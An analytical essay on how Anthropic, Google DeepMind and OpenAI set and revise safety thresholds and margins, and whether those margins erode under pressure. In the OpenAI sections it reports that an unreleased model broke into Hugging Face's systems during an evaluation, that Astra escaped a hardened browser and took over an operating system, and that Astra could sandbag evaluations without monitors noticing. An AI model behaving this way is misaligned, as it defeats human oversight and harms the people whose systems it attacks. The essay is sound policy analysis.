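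The edition published that month made such changes routine. According to the changelog, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in the policy because predefined ones could miss new risks or be too conservative, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It also downgraded its self-replication threshold to a "checkpoint", which required more testing and preparation but no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. The company had decided that the abilities it originally described did not require ASL-3.

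These reasons are sensible, and any company would learn from a year of running evaluations. But after October 2024 Anthropic could move a cut-off without a board vote or a public amendment, so the policy's revision history would no longer show it if the margins shrank.

### Ruling out an automated researcher

The best-documented case concerns AI R&D-4, Anthropic's name for its junior-researcher threshold. If a model crossed it, Anthropic needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that the model would not cause serious harm by pursuing its own goals.

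Anthropic's system cards for two successive models show how the evidence changed:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Roughly at the cut-offs, including 0.604 against 0.6 on one set of research tasks | Past most cut-offs |
| Staff surveyed | 18, mostly very heavy users | 16, from a wider range of roles |
| Survey cut-off set in advance | Fewer than half think it can replace a junior researcher, and the median speed-up is below 3x | None |
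| First answers | Two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | Three thought replacement likely within three months, and two thought it already possible |
| Reported final count | 0 of 18 thought it crossed the threshold | 0 of 16 |

Anthropic had described the 0.6 cut-off as conservative. A score below it would rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and a score above it would call for closer scrutiny. When Opus 4.5 scored just above the cut-off, the company turned to the survey and to staff impressions of how the model handled long projects. It argued that the tests covered short tasks from a researcher's day, not weeks of independent work.

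For the next model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that most of the automated tests were saturated, meaning that models now scored too well for the results to help rule anything out. On a task to make code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, more than twice its result with the standard one and well above the 300-fold level that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic called its case for the rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and added that "the margin to the threshold is unclear". In its update log, the company regretted how subjective this rule-out was.

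The survey became the main evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several faults in it. The lowest answer staff could choose was a chance below 50%, so the count would still have been zero if all sixteen people had thought the chance was 40%. Staff could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to decide about the threshold. The company then questioned only the five people whose answers suggested that the model might cross it. According to Anthropic, they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned that one of the five never directly gave a new answer. Nobody would have found out if any of the other eleven had misunderstood the question in the opposite way.

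METR saw no sign that the follow-ups put strong pressure on staff, although it had only summaries of them. It agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's published evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

Saturation explains most of this better than erosion does. A model can excel at short tasks and still be unable to do the job, and Anthropic had said from the start that a score above 0.6 would only call for a closer look. Dropping the survey's preset cut-off did not change the result. Opus 4.6 would have met the earlier standard even on the first answers, in which only 5 of 16 people thought replacement was likely or already possible and the median speed-up was 2x. The new question was also more demanding, because it asked staff to allow for three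 months of better tools.

The strongest evidence against erosion is that Anthropic then wrote a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6. It had promised with Opus 4.5 to do this for every clearly more capable model, so that compliance would not depend on a close call about the AI R&D-4 threshold. The *Sabotage Risk Report* put the risk at "very low but not negligible". Writing it was the main extra step that crossing the threshold would have required.

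Even so, the tests had stopped giving early warning, and the evidence that replaced them was easier to interpret in the company's favour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought it was right to release the model but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down".

### Karnofsky on the pressure to find nothing

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold was fairly inexpensive to cross, but its CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds were not. CBRN-4 covered models that could raise a second-tier state's bioweapons programme to the level of a first-tier one, and AI R&D-5 covered models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

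Holden Karnofsky began working full-time on the policy at Anthropic in January 2025 and led the development of the version that replaced these thresholds in February 2026. Writing in a personal capacity when that version was released, he said that declaring a model over either threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company. The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, which he thought would have had little benefit to the public. He described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards would be strong enough. But he also wrote, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

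His account of the pressure is credible because it is awkward for his employer and he was in a position to feel that pressure. But he also had a reason to stress it, since he was defending a policy with fewer binding commitments. His view that the decisions were reasonable is weaker evidence. He helped run the process, and people who sincerely regard each change as a correction would say the same, as the shuttle engineers might have.

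Karnofsky's solution was for companies not to attach excessive consequences to unwelcome findings, which he expects would make their risk reports more honest. That would weaken one step of the erosion argument, although a gate needs some consequences to serve a purpose.

### A virology cut-off that moved

Anthropic changed the cut-off for one of the CBRN-4 tests between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In this test, experts with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. Graders then counted the critical failures in each protocol, out of a possible 18.

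Anthropic had registered two warning signs for Opus 4.5 in advance: an average of fewer than 4.5 failures with the model's help, and an average score more than twice that of the internet-only group. The Opus 4.5 group averaged 5.8 failures and scored 1.97 times as high as the internet-only group, just below the second cut-off. Anthropic wrote in the same card that these cut-offs were "highly conservative" and that it might change them, because even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol and written protocols may be a poor guide to laboratory success.

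For Opus 4.6, after further analysis and talks with experts, Anthropic lowered the failure cut-off from 4.5 to 1.8, so a model had to help people much more before it counted as a warning sign. The new card's criteria for this trial do not include the 2x score ratio. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 failures, too many to meet either cut-off.

We can roughly estimate how much the gate loosened by assuming that the 18 possible failures are equally likely and independent. When protocols average 4.5 failures, each failure has a 25% chance of occurring, so a protocol's chance of having none is 0.75¹⁸, or about 1 in 180. When they average 1.8, each has a 10% chance, and the chance of having none rises to 0.9¹⁸, or about 1 in 7.

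Both cut-offs are defensible. If a group produces one flawless protocol in 180, the model is probably not yet giving it dangerous help, so a cut-off at that level contains a large margin. At one in seven, some users would already be writing flawless protocols, so any remaining margin would have to come from the difference between writing a protocol and carrying it out in a laboratory. Anthropic gave a reason for the change but did not say how large a margin either cut-off contained.

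This case fits the erosion argument better than AI R&D-4 does. Anthropic loosened the cut-off immediately after a near miss, in an area where Karnofsky reported heavy pressure. But Anthropic had published its doubts about the cut-off before it tested Opus 4.6, it consulted experts, and the change did not reduce its failure count. A serious alternative explanation is that the original cut-off was badly set.

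The trials also had different time limits, which makes them even harder to compare. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial, four in the Opus 4.5 trial and three in the Opus 4.6 trial. A group with less time will probably make more mistakes, so the same cut-off is more lenient in a shorter trial.

### Rewording the thresholds in 2026

A company can also make a deployment requirement easier to meet by redefining the danger. In 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for novel weapons once.

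In version 3.0, published in February, Anthropic set the research threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Under version 3.1, published on 2 April, the threshold is crossed if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI and automated research is a plausible cause.

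Anthropic said that readers had found the old wording ambiguous. It could have meant doubling the overall rate of AI progress, which Anthropic intended, or only doubling researchers' productivity. In the company's example, a normal year brings 3x progress from computation and 3x from better methods, or 9x in total, so doubling the overall rate would bring 9², or 81x. Doubling researchers' productivity would bring only 3 × 3², or 27x, even if it doubled the pace of better methods.

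The company says in its update log that the change does not significantly alter the policy's substance, but it admits to "some substantive changes" in the policy's own changelog. One such change replaces a fixed historical baseline with the company's estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which outsiders will find harder to check.

Anthropic changed the research threshold again in version 3.4, in July. The rate must now be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI. The trend must also seem "likely" to accelerate further, whereas previously it was enough that it "could".

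Suppose AI capabilities normally grow by 10 points a year on some index, and obstacles would now cut this to 5 if AI tools weren't making up the difference. Progress continues at 10, twice the rate expected without those tools, so version 3.1 would probably count the threshold as crossed if growth could then speed up. Version 3.4 requires at least 20 points a year. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a constant or slowing rate would not qualify. It conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

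Version 3.3, on 26 May, changed the novel-weapons threshold. It used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could complete the whole process without recruiting one. The new threshold is harder to cross in one respect, because substituting for an expert is more than helping one, but easier in another, because the harm now needs only to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

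In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the new wording a clarification of its original intent and said that its earlier arguments for ruling out the threshold would still work under it. That is a useful check, but it doesn't show that every model over the old threshold would also be over the new one. Anthropic also said in the card that it was uncertain how far models might speed up weapons work by people who already have expertise. Such help could have been "significant" under the old wording but might not count as substitution under the new one.

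Real learning is a good explanation for much of this. The phrase "two years of progress in one" was vague, and people who tried to apply it would soon have noticed. Opus 4.8 was also weaker than the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, so its release probably didn't depend on the new weapons wording. But both changes to the research threshold mostly made it harder to cross, while AI progress was speeding up. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview under version 3.1, which was in force for less than four weeks. Erosion would produce this timing, but it could also arise innocently, because staff are most likely to find a flaw in a definition when they have to apply it to an important model.

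### Strong results without an explanation

Anthropic's cases are easier to examine because it publishes more of its cut-offs. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) criticizes developers for usually failing to explain why strong results indicate safety. OpenAI's o3 did well on all four biology tests that the company reported, and matched or beat human experts on three. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, but didn't say what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison.

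Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether a company has a wide margin, a thin one or none. A margin could therefore shrink unnoticed, though the lack of an explanation doesn't prove that any has. Companies may have good reasons that they keep private, and in biology some of those reasons could be dangerous to publish. A commenter on the essay defended high cut-offs, arguing that good test scores often don't translate into practical usefulness.

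Two of the essay's details are closer to direct evidence. Anthropic had said that one biology test was saturated for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it said they were below the cut-off and did not repeat the warning. Stein-Perlman also notes that Anthropic gave models one attempt at AI research tasks, although in 2023 it had planned to allow ten. On the 2023 autonomy test, allowing only one attempt would have removed most of the gate's strictness.

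Part of the hidden margin that seems to have disappeared here came back. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran its automated research tests 30 times each and mostly reported the best score. Google DeepMind also made its scoring stricter, recalculating its one AI research result to allow several attempts, which raised the score from about 0.15 to about 0.72. A company steadily reducing its hidden margin would have had no reason to make such changes.

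### How to tell erosion from its rivals

The competing explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Erosion | Most changes loosen the gate, cluster around contested releases, and occur where crossing is expensive |
| Real learning | New evidence comes before the change, and some changes tighten the gate |
| Badly set cut-off | Experts who don't know any model's score also reject the old cut-off |
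| Saturated test | Models that are clearly safe also pass, and a harder test with a preset cut-off replaces the old one |

The direction of changes is the easiest to check. If honest corrections were equally likely to loosen or tighten the gate, the chance that six in a row would loosen it is 1 in 64. But a fair count would include every change, even unremarkable ones, and critics or the company singled out the cases here. Checking some cut-offs more closely than others could also produce a one-sided record, even if every correction was right. To distinguish this from deliberate loosening, a company would have to review a random sample of the cut-offs that no model has crossed.

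Scoring each model under both the old and the new rule would show whether changing the rule affected a decision. Anyone can do this for the virology trial with the published failure counts, and the change did not affect the decision for Opus 4.6. This is much harder for the research threshold, because outsiders don't have Anthropic's estimate of how fast AI would progress without AI's help.

The most informative test would be for Anthropic to ask several virologists, who knew neither the models' results nor the release dates, how many critical failures would start to worry them. If most said about two, the original cut-off of 4.5 was probably a mistake. If most said four or five, the company gave up caution that independent experts would have kept.

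## Whether stated margins have held up better

If visible margins last longer, a company should find it harder to cut a margin once it has published it. Published margins are much easier to track than hidden ones, because anyone can compare successive editions of a framework to see whether a margin was cut. But of the three companies, only Anthropic has ever published the size of a margin.

### The fate of the 6x buffer

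Anthropic's buffer of 6x effective compute took effect on 19 September 2023 and lasted until 15 October 2024, when the company replaced the policy that set it and listed the ways the company had fallen short of that policy. Anthropic disclosed that its evaluations in one unnamed domain "were not explicitly designed" to establish the 6x buffer. Its techniques could not give confident predictions about a buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

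The new policy dropped the numerical buffer and a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. It required testers to match the effort Anthropic expected from adversaries, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. In the changelog, Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model needed, although doing so remained "an aspirational goal".

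The same edition lengthened one of the test intervals from three months to six. Anthropic had finished its latest round three days late and had found that, with the shorter interval, teams tested more often but less thoroughly. This is a good reason for the change, since rushed elicitation causes errors. But a longer interval requires a larger margin. Suppose that better tools and fine-tuning improve a model by 1.5x every three months. Over six months they improve it by 1.5², or 2.25x, so the part of the buffer that covers this growth has to be 1.5 times as large. Because the size of the buffer was no longer stated, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had allowed for this.

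Anthropic did disclose the shortfall. Because the policy stated a number, the company's compliance review could check whether it had been met, and the review found a failure that no outsider could have found. A similar failure would be hard even to define under the replacement wording, which required only that models be "sufficiently far" from a threshold. The disclosure was not ideal, since the company was reporting on itself, up to a year late, on the day it abolished the requirement.

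However, the margin did not last. By comparison, the pressure-vessel factor of 4 stayed in use for about 50 years and the reactor rule's 2% for 26.

Commercial pressure does not obviously explain why Anthropic dropped the 6x margin. Anthropic has not reported that any model was close to the cut-offs at the time, and its explanation is consistent with the policy, which gave no conversion between test scores and compute. The tests may have been just as strict afterwards. Still, a reactor operator that could not demonstrate a smaller error had to keep the full 2%, whereas Anthropic treated its inability to measure the margin as a reason to drop the figure. It could have kept 6x as a default and published a rough conversion for others to criticise. The 2% worked as a default even though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff never found a calculation behind it, which weakens the objection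 that a number nobody can verify gives false reassurance.

### Claude Opus 4 and the grey zone

Anthropic's precautionary default held up better in practice. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help novices with chemical or biological weapons, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic later wrote that it had done so at a reasonable cost and had been improving the safeguards since.

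Karnofsky says that researchers prioritized the necessary classifiers largely because the policy required protection against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He doubts that Anthropic would have achieved the same protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether it was worth all the effort.

In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which from 14 May 2025 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or employees whom a foreign state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them one. According to Karnofsky, some staff had believed that the standard was supposed to stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal he considered unrealistic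 in the time available. The default stayed in place, but the safeguards it called for became easier to provide. The company's argument for the change is plausible, though the timing is what one would expect from erosion.

Anthropic then investigated whether the precaution had been necessary. It supported a large laboratory trial, among other work, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models tend to arrive before such studies finish. In February 2026, more than nine months after the activation, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high and could not make a good case that it was low. He calls this the "grey zone".

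In an invented example, a company applies safeguards unless it can put the chance that a model is dangerous below 5%, but governments and rival companies will act only if the chance is above 90%. If the chance is 30%, the company has to pay for safeguards, but its evidence won't persuade anyone else to act. A more cautious limit of 1% would widen the gap between the two thresholds, and the company would start paying earlier with no stronger case to present to outsiders.

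Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the danger to convince governments. Anthropic's 2023 plan had relied on something like that. The company hoped that by the time models needed safeguards too difficult for one company, the danger would be clear to the world and governments would help.

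### What version 3.0 removed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy again. Under the earlier editions, it had committed itself to pausing development or deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, list what disappeared along with that commitment:

- Anthropic had planned to protect its more dangerous future models against theft by state-level attackers. It now recommends such protection for the whole industry and does not promise to provide it alone.
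- It no longer has to write an "affirmative case" when a model can do a junior researcher's job, because it abolished that threshold.
- It stopped specifying safeguards for levels of ability beyond the next one.
- Radiological and nuclear weapons left the list of risks without an explanation.

Version 3.0 also dropped the last general requirement for a margin, which in version 2.2 had allowed ordinary safeguards only for models "sufficiently far below" the thresholds. Earlier that month, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the junior-researcher threshold, while admitting that the margin was unclear.

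Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them. It also introduced risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", which lists public goals. Anthropic grades its own progress toward these goals, but they are not hard commitments.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests had left it unsure whether models had passed its thresholds, which weakened its case for action by others. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to provide the later safeguards. On this last point, Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND calls its highest level of security "currently not possible" and says developers would probably need help from the national security community. Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible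 way to be ready by then except by pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

The company also argued that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic says it could have defined the future safeguards so that compliance was easy, but rejected this option because it thought this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. It chose to make its retreat visible instead. Defining the safeguards that way would have been a clear case of hidden erosion, because the pause commitment would have stayed in the text while requiring much less.

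The old commitment always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through the earlier editions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

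Version 3.0 instead starts from the lower level of safeguards, and Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. Uncertainty about competitors, which used to keep the stronger safeguards in place, now leaves the company free to proceed.

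### The charge of broken promises

Anthropic had called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Critics accused the company of breaking that promise. Some said employees had assured them the policy was binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Williams and Freund report that the change led some people to lose trust in Anthropic, and they fault the company for not correcting the impression that the commitment was firm.

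Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, and that he had never counted on companies pausing voluntarily. He wanted a testing ground for regulation, wider agreement about the risks, and pressure on companies to build safeguards. He concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. He thinks revising the policy on principle was better than waiting until the last moment, which would have signalled that companies drop safety commitments as soon as they become inconvenient.

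Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but became more positive about it. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. Using the clause would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. They prefer dropping the commitment openly, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still think the change makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, and they fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable to the new reports.

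Much of this dispute is about whether a pause would have been wise and, separately, whether people were entitled to rely on the promise of one. The order of events matters more for judging how durable stated rules are. Anthropic withdrew its most demanding public rule before any model had forced it to pause, because it expected that one might. Publicity made the withdrawal damaging to the company and impossible to hide, but did not prevent it.

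Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it can still pause. In late November 2026 it halted the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's news report, which counts against the most cynical reading of the rewrite. But outsiders can't predict a voluntary pause from the policy, and they can't cite a broken rule if the company decides not to pause.

### Whether the consequence matters more than visibility

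The rule that led to ASL-3 and the commitment to pause were both public. The main difference was how much Anthropic would have to give up to follow them. Anthropic could provide the ASL-3 safeguards and keep selling its models, so it applied them on uncertain evidence. Crossing the next thresholds could have meant pausing for years, and Karnofsky described heavy pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them.

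A simple calculation shows how the cost of safeguards can create such pressure. Suppose a company values the harm from a dangerous model at 20 units and expects safeguards to prevent all of it. If the model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, the safeguards prevent 6 units of expected harm. If the safeguards cost 1 unit, the company will apply them, as it would at any chance of danger above 5%. If they cost 10 units, it will apply them only if that chance is above 50%.

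Now suppose the company's published rule calls for safeguards at 5%. When safeguards are cheap, the rule matches the company's own judgement. When they are expensive, the company thinks the rule is mistaken for every model with a chance between 5% and 50%. It can then obey anyway, find reasons to doubt the evidence, or change the rule. Publishing the rule doesn't remove this conflict, but it makes changing the rule harder to hide.

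This suggests splitting a severe consequence into steps. A company might run extra tests at 5%, restrict access at 20% and pause at 50%. Anthropic considers something similar in version 3.0, writing that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

Milder consequences also protect less. If the danger is that a foreign state steals the weights, extra tests won't prevent the theft. A severe consequence can also make a company prepare, as happened with the ASL-3 classifiers when releases depended on them. Karnofsky expects that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews will still motivate staff to meet the new goals, but he calls this an open question.

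The burden of keeping a margin does not fully explain whether it lasted. The 6x buffer disappeared although no model is known to have made it burdensome to keep. Anthropic's history is also weak evidence about the effect of burden, because its less burdensome safeguards were also the ones it already knew how to build. The other two companies' records provide a little more evidence.

### Google DeepMind's changing test schedule

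Google DeepMind has never published the size of its buffer, so the testing schedule is easiest to compare across editions. The first framework set testing intervals of 6x in effective compute and three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3.1 of the framework replaces them with a judgement of whether a later version of a model has improved enough to need a new full assessment.

Google DeepMind moved from numbers towards judgement, as Anthropic did in 2024, when it replaced a three-month testing interval with testing often "enough". The company may well test more often than it used to, since it releases models frequently, but outsiders no longer have a date they can use to check.

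Google DeepMind's alert thresholds can also move, even after a model has reached one. This resembles the "overly conservative" clause in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Anthropic had to show that a buffer was larger than 6x, which was hard to check, but Google DeepMind has published no buffer size to compare with. Google also withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public at first, which shows that it will restrict a model over safety concerns but gives little indication of how much margin its alert thresholds contain.

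### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, limited the deployment or development of models based on their level of risk, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. Under version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development.

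Version 2 also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the company for generally not specifying how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

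OpenAI has nevertheless used the High level as a precaution. It did so for GPT-5 in biology, then prepared to do the same for cybersecurity. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, a type of hacking exercise, had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. At that average rate, a 20-point margin would last about five weeks. OpenAI therefore began planning as though each new model could reach High, and announced this on 10 December (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

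Planning one model ahead works like a margin for growth between tests. OpenAI did not say how large this margin was, but it rightly announced the approach before the model that needed it arrived.

The harder test came in August 2026 with Astra. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Events then moved quickly:

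- On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.
- On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.
- On 28 August, it restarted that run under new safety and security requirements.
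- On 1 September, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.
- On 3 September, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and at first allowed only a small group of testers to use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". The company put the compute needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI did not invoke the clause about rivals in its announcements about Astra.

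OpenAI left the grey zone after 25 days, while Anthropic spent more than nine months in it over biological weapons. The difference is probably mostly because testers can let a model attack software on their own machines but can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. With these results, OpenAI no longer had to rely on indirect evidence.

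The published rule therefore held under pressure, but it was not OpenAI's only reason to slow down. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI describes the two-week pause as a response to both that incident and the evidence about Astra, so it might have slowed down even without a framework.

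The break-in also shows the risk of leaving too little margin. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. A rule that extended monitoring to models somewhat below the level of concern might have covered this one.

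It is also unclear how much margin the release itself contained. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, and other safeguards should catch some of the requests it didn't refuse. But OpenAI published no threshold for "sufficiently" minimising the risk, so readers can't tell whether a failure rate of 8.5% was comfortably good enough or only just. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that, in adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it, which is a warning for future gates.

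OpenAI is now revising the framework because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models are approaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as still in progress. As of December, version 2 remains in force. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the revision will tighten or loosen the rules.

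There is also a dispute about who will apply the stated margins. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

For now, OpenAI says that it will "slow or stop" work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, as its framework requires. Anthropic had given up a similar commitment six months before Astra. The companies may have different values, but they also faced different consequences for keeping their commitments. OpenAI faced weeks of delay and knew roughly what it had to build, while Anthropic expected a pause of perhaps years with no clear way to end it. This fits the idea that whether a company keeps a rule depends more on how severe the consequences are than on how visible the rule is. OpenAI's rule has also not yet been tested by the kind of pause that Anthropic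 avoided.

### The published record

The table covers the margins and rules that the three companies stated publicly.

| Margin or rule | How visible it was | What tested it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 6x buffer (2023) | Size, unit and reason public, but no conversion to test scores | The company's own compliance review | Tests in one domain were not designed for it, and Anthropic dropped the number after 13 months |
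| Anthropic's three-month test interval (2023) | Fully public | A late round of tests and concern about rushed work | Anthropic doubled it to six months |
| Anthropic's "sufficiently far below" requirement (2024) | Stated, with no size | Claude Opus 4.6, whose margin was unclear | Anthropic cleared the model, then left the requirement out of version 3.0 |
| Anthropic's precautionary default for novice weapons | Public rule, with no set standard of proof | Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 | Anthropic applied ASL-3 and has kept it |
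| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Public, with an escape clause | The prospect of models needing safeguards it could not provide | Anthropic withdrew it before it forced a pause |
| Google DeepMind's test schedule | Intervals public, buffer unsized | Later revisions of the framework | Judgement replaced the numbers |
| OpenAI's precautionary High level in cybersecurity | Announced, with no size | Fast-rising hacking scores in late 2025 | OpenAI treated a model as High from February 2026 |
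| OpenAI's Critical rule | Written criteria, but no test cut-off | Astra in August 2026 | OpenAI paused some work, added safeguards and released the model 27 days after its first warning |

The precautionary rules have held up best. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did the same for the models it treated as High and again for Astra. The numerical margins have held up less well. Anthropic dropped its buffer, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind kept its original test schedule.

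The table cannot show whether hidden margins have held up even worse, because every row concerns something a company published. A hidden margin that kept its full size for three years would have no row, since it would produce no announcement or changelog entry. Hidden margins that shrank unnoticed are missing too.

Adding the known cases of hidden margins would not fix this, because outsiders usually discover a hidden margin only when a company changes it. Suppose companies have ten visible margins and ten hidden ones, and five of each disappear. Outsiders see what happens to all the visible margins, but they learn about only two of the hidden ones that disappeared and none of those that lasted. They would calculate that 50% of visible margins and 100% of hidden ones disappeared, even though the true rate is 50% for both.

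The sample is also too small to show how long margins with a published size usually last, because it includes only one, the 6x buffer. A fair comparison would need someone who can see both published and unpublished margins. The EU's AI Office receives unredacted frameworks from the companies that sign its code, so it could record their unpublished margins now and check in a few years which ones are still there.

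## What an honest record of a margin requires

A regulator who records a margin today and checks it in a few years needs the same facts both times, and so does an outsider who compares two published documents. A visible margin comes with a size, a unit and reasons. To see it being spent, a reader also needs:

- the developer's best estimate of the test result at which the danger begins, with a range
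- the cut-off
- the test conditions, such as tools, tries and time limits
- who may reduce the margin, and on what evidence
- a dated log of every change, with the old value, the new value and the reason

Test conditions are easy to leave out of the record, but a company can change the margin by changing them, even if the other figures stay the same.

### One entry, written twice

In an invented example, a company tests a model called Heron on 400 hard laboratory questions. Its experts think that a model able to answer 80% of them, with the best prompting and tools available, would give a novice real help with a biological weapon. When the company tested an older model with both its routine methods and the best available ones, the routine score was 15 points lower. With 400 questions, sampling error can lower a score by about another 5 points. The company therefore sets the cut-off for its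 routine test 20 points lower, at 60%. Heron scores 52% on that test.

If the margin is hidden, the published entry is short:

> Heron. Laboratory questions: 52%. Cut-off: 60%. Ordinary safeguards apply.

If the margin is visible, the entry looks like this:

| Item | Entry for Heron |
|---|---|
| Feared ability | Real help for a novice making a known biological weapon |
| Test conditions | 400 questions, one try each, with a search tool |
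| Best estimate of the danger point | 80% with the best available methods (experts' guesses ran from 70% to 90%) |
| Cut-off | 60% with routine methods |
| Margin | 20 percentage points |
| Reasons | 15 points for weak elicitation, measured on one older model, and 5 points for sampling error |
| Not covered | Methods invented after the test, later versions of Heron, attackers who combine several models |
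| Who may reduce it | The safety committee, with an outside reviewer's agreement, before anyone sees the next model's score |
| Evidence needed for a cut | A new comparison of routine and best methods, or a longer test |
| Result | 52%, which is 8 points below the cut-off |
| Log | 1 March: company set the margin at 20 points. No changes since |

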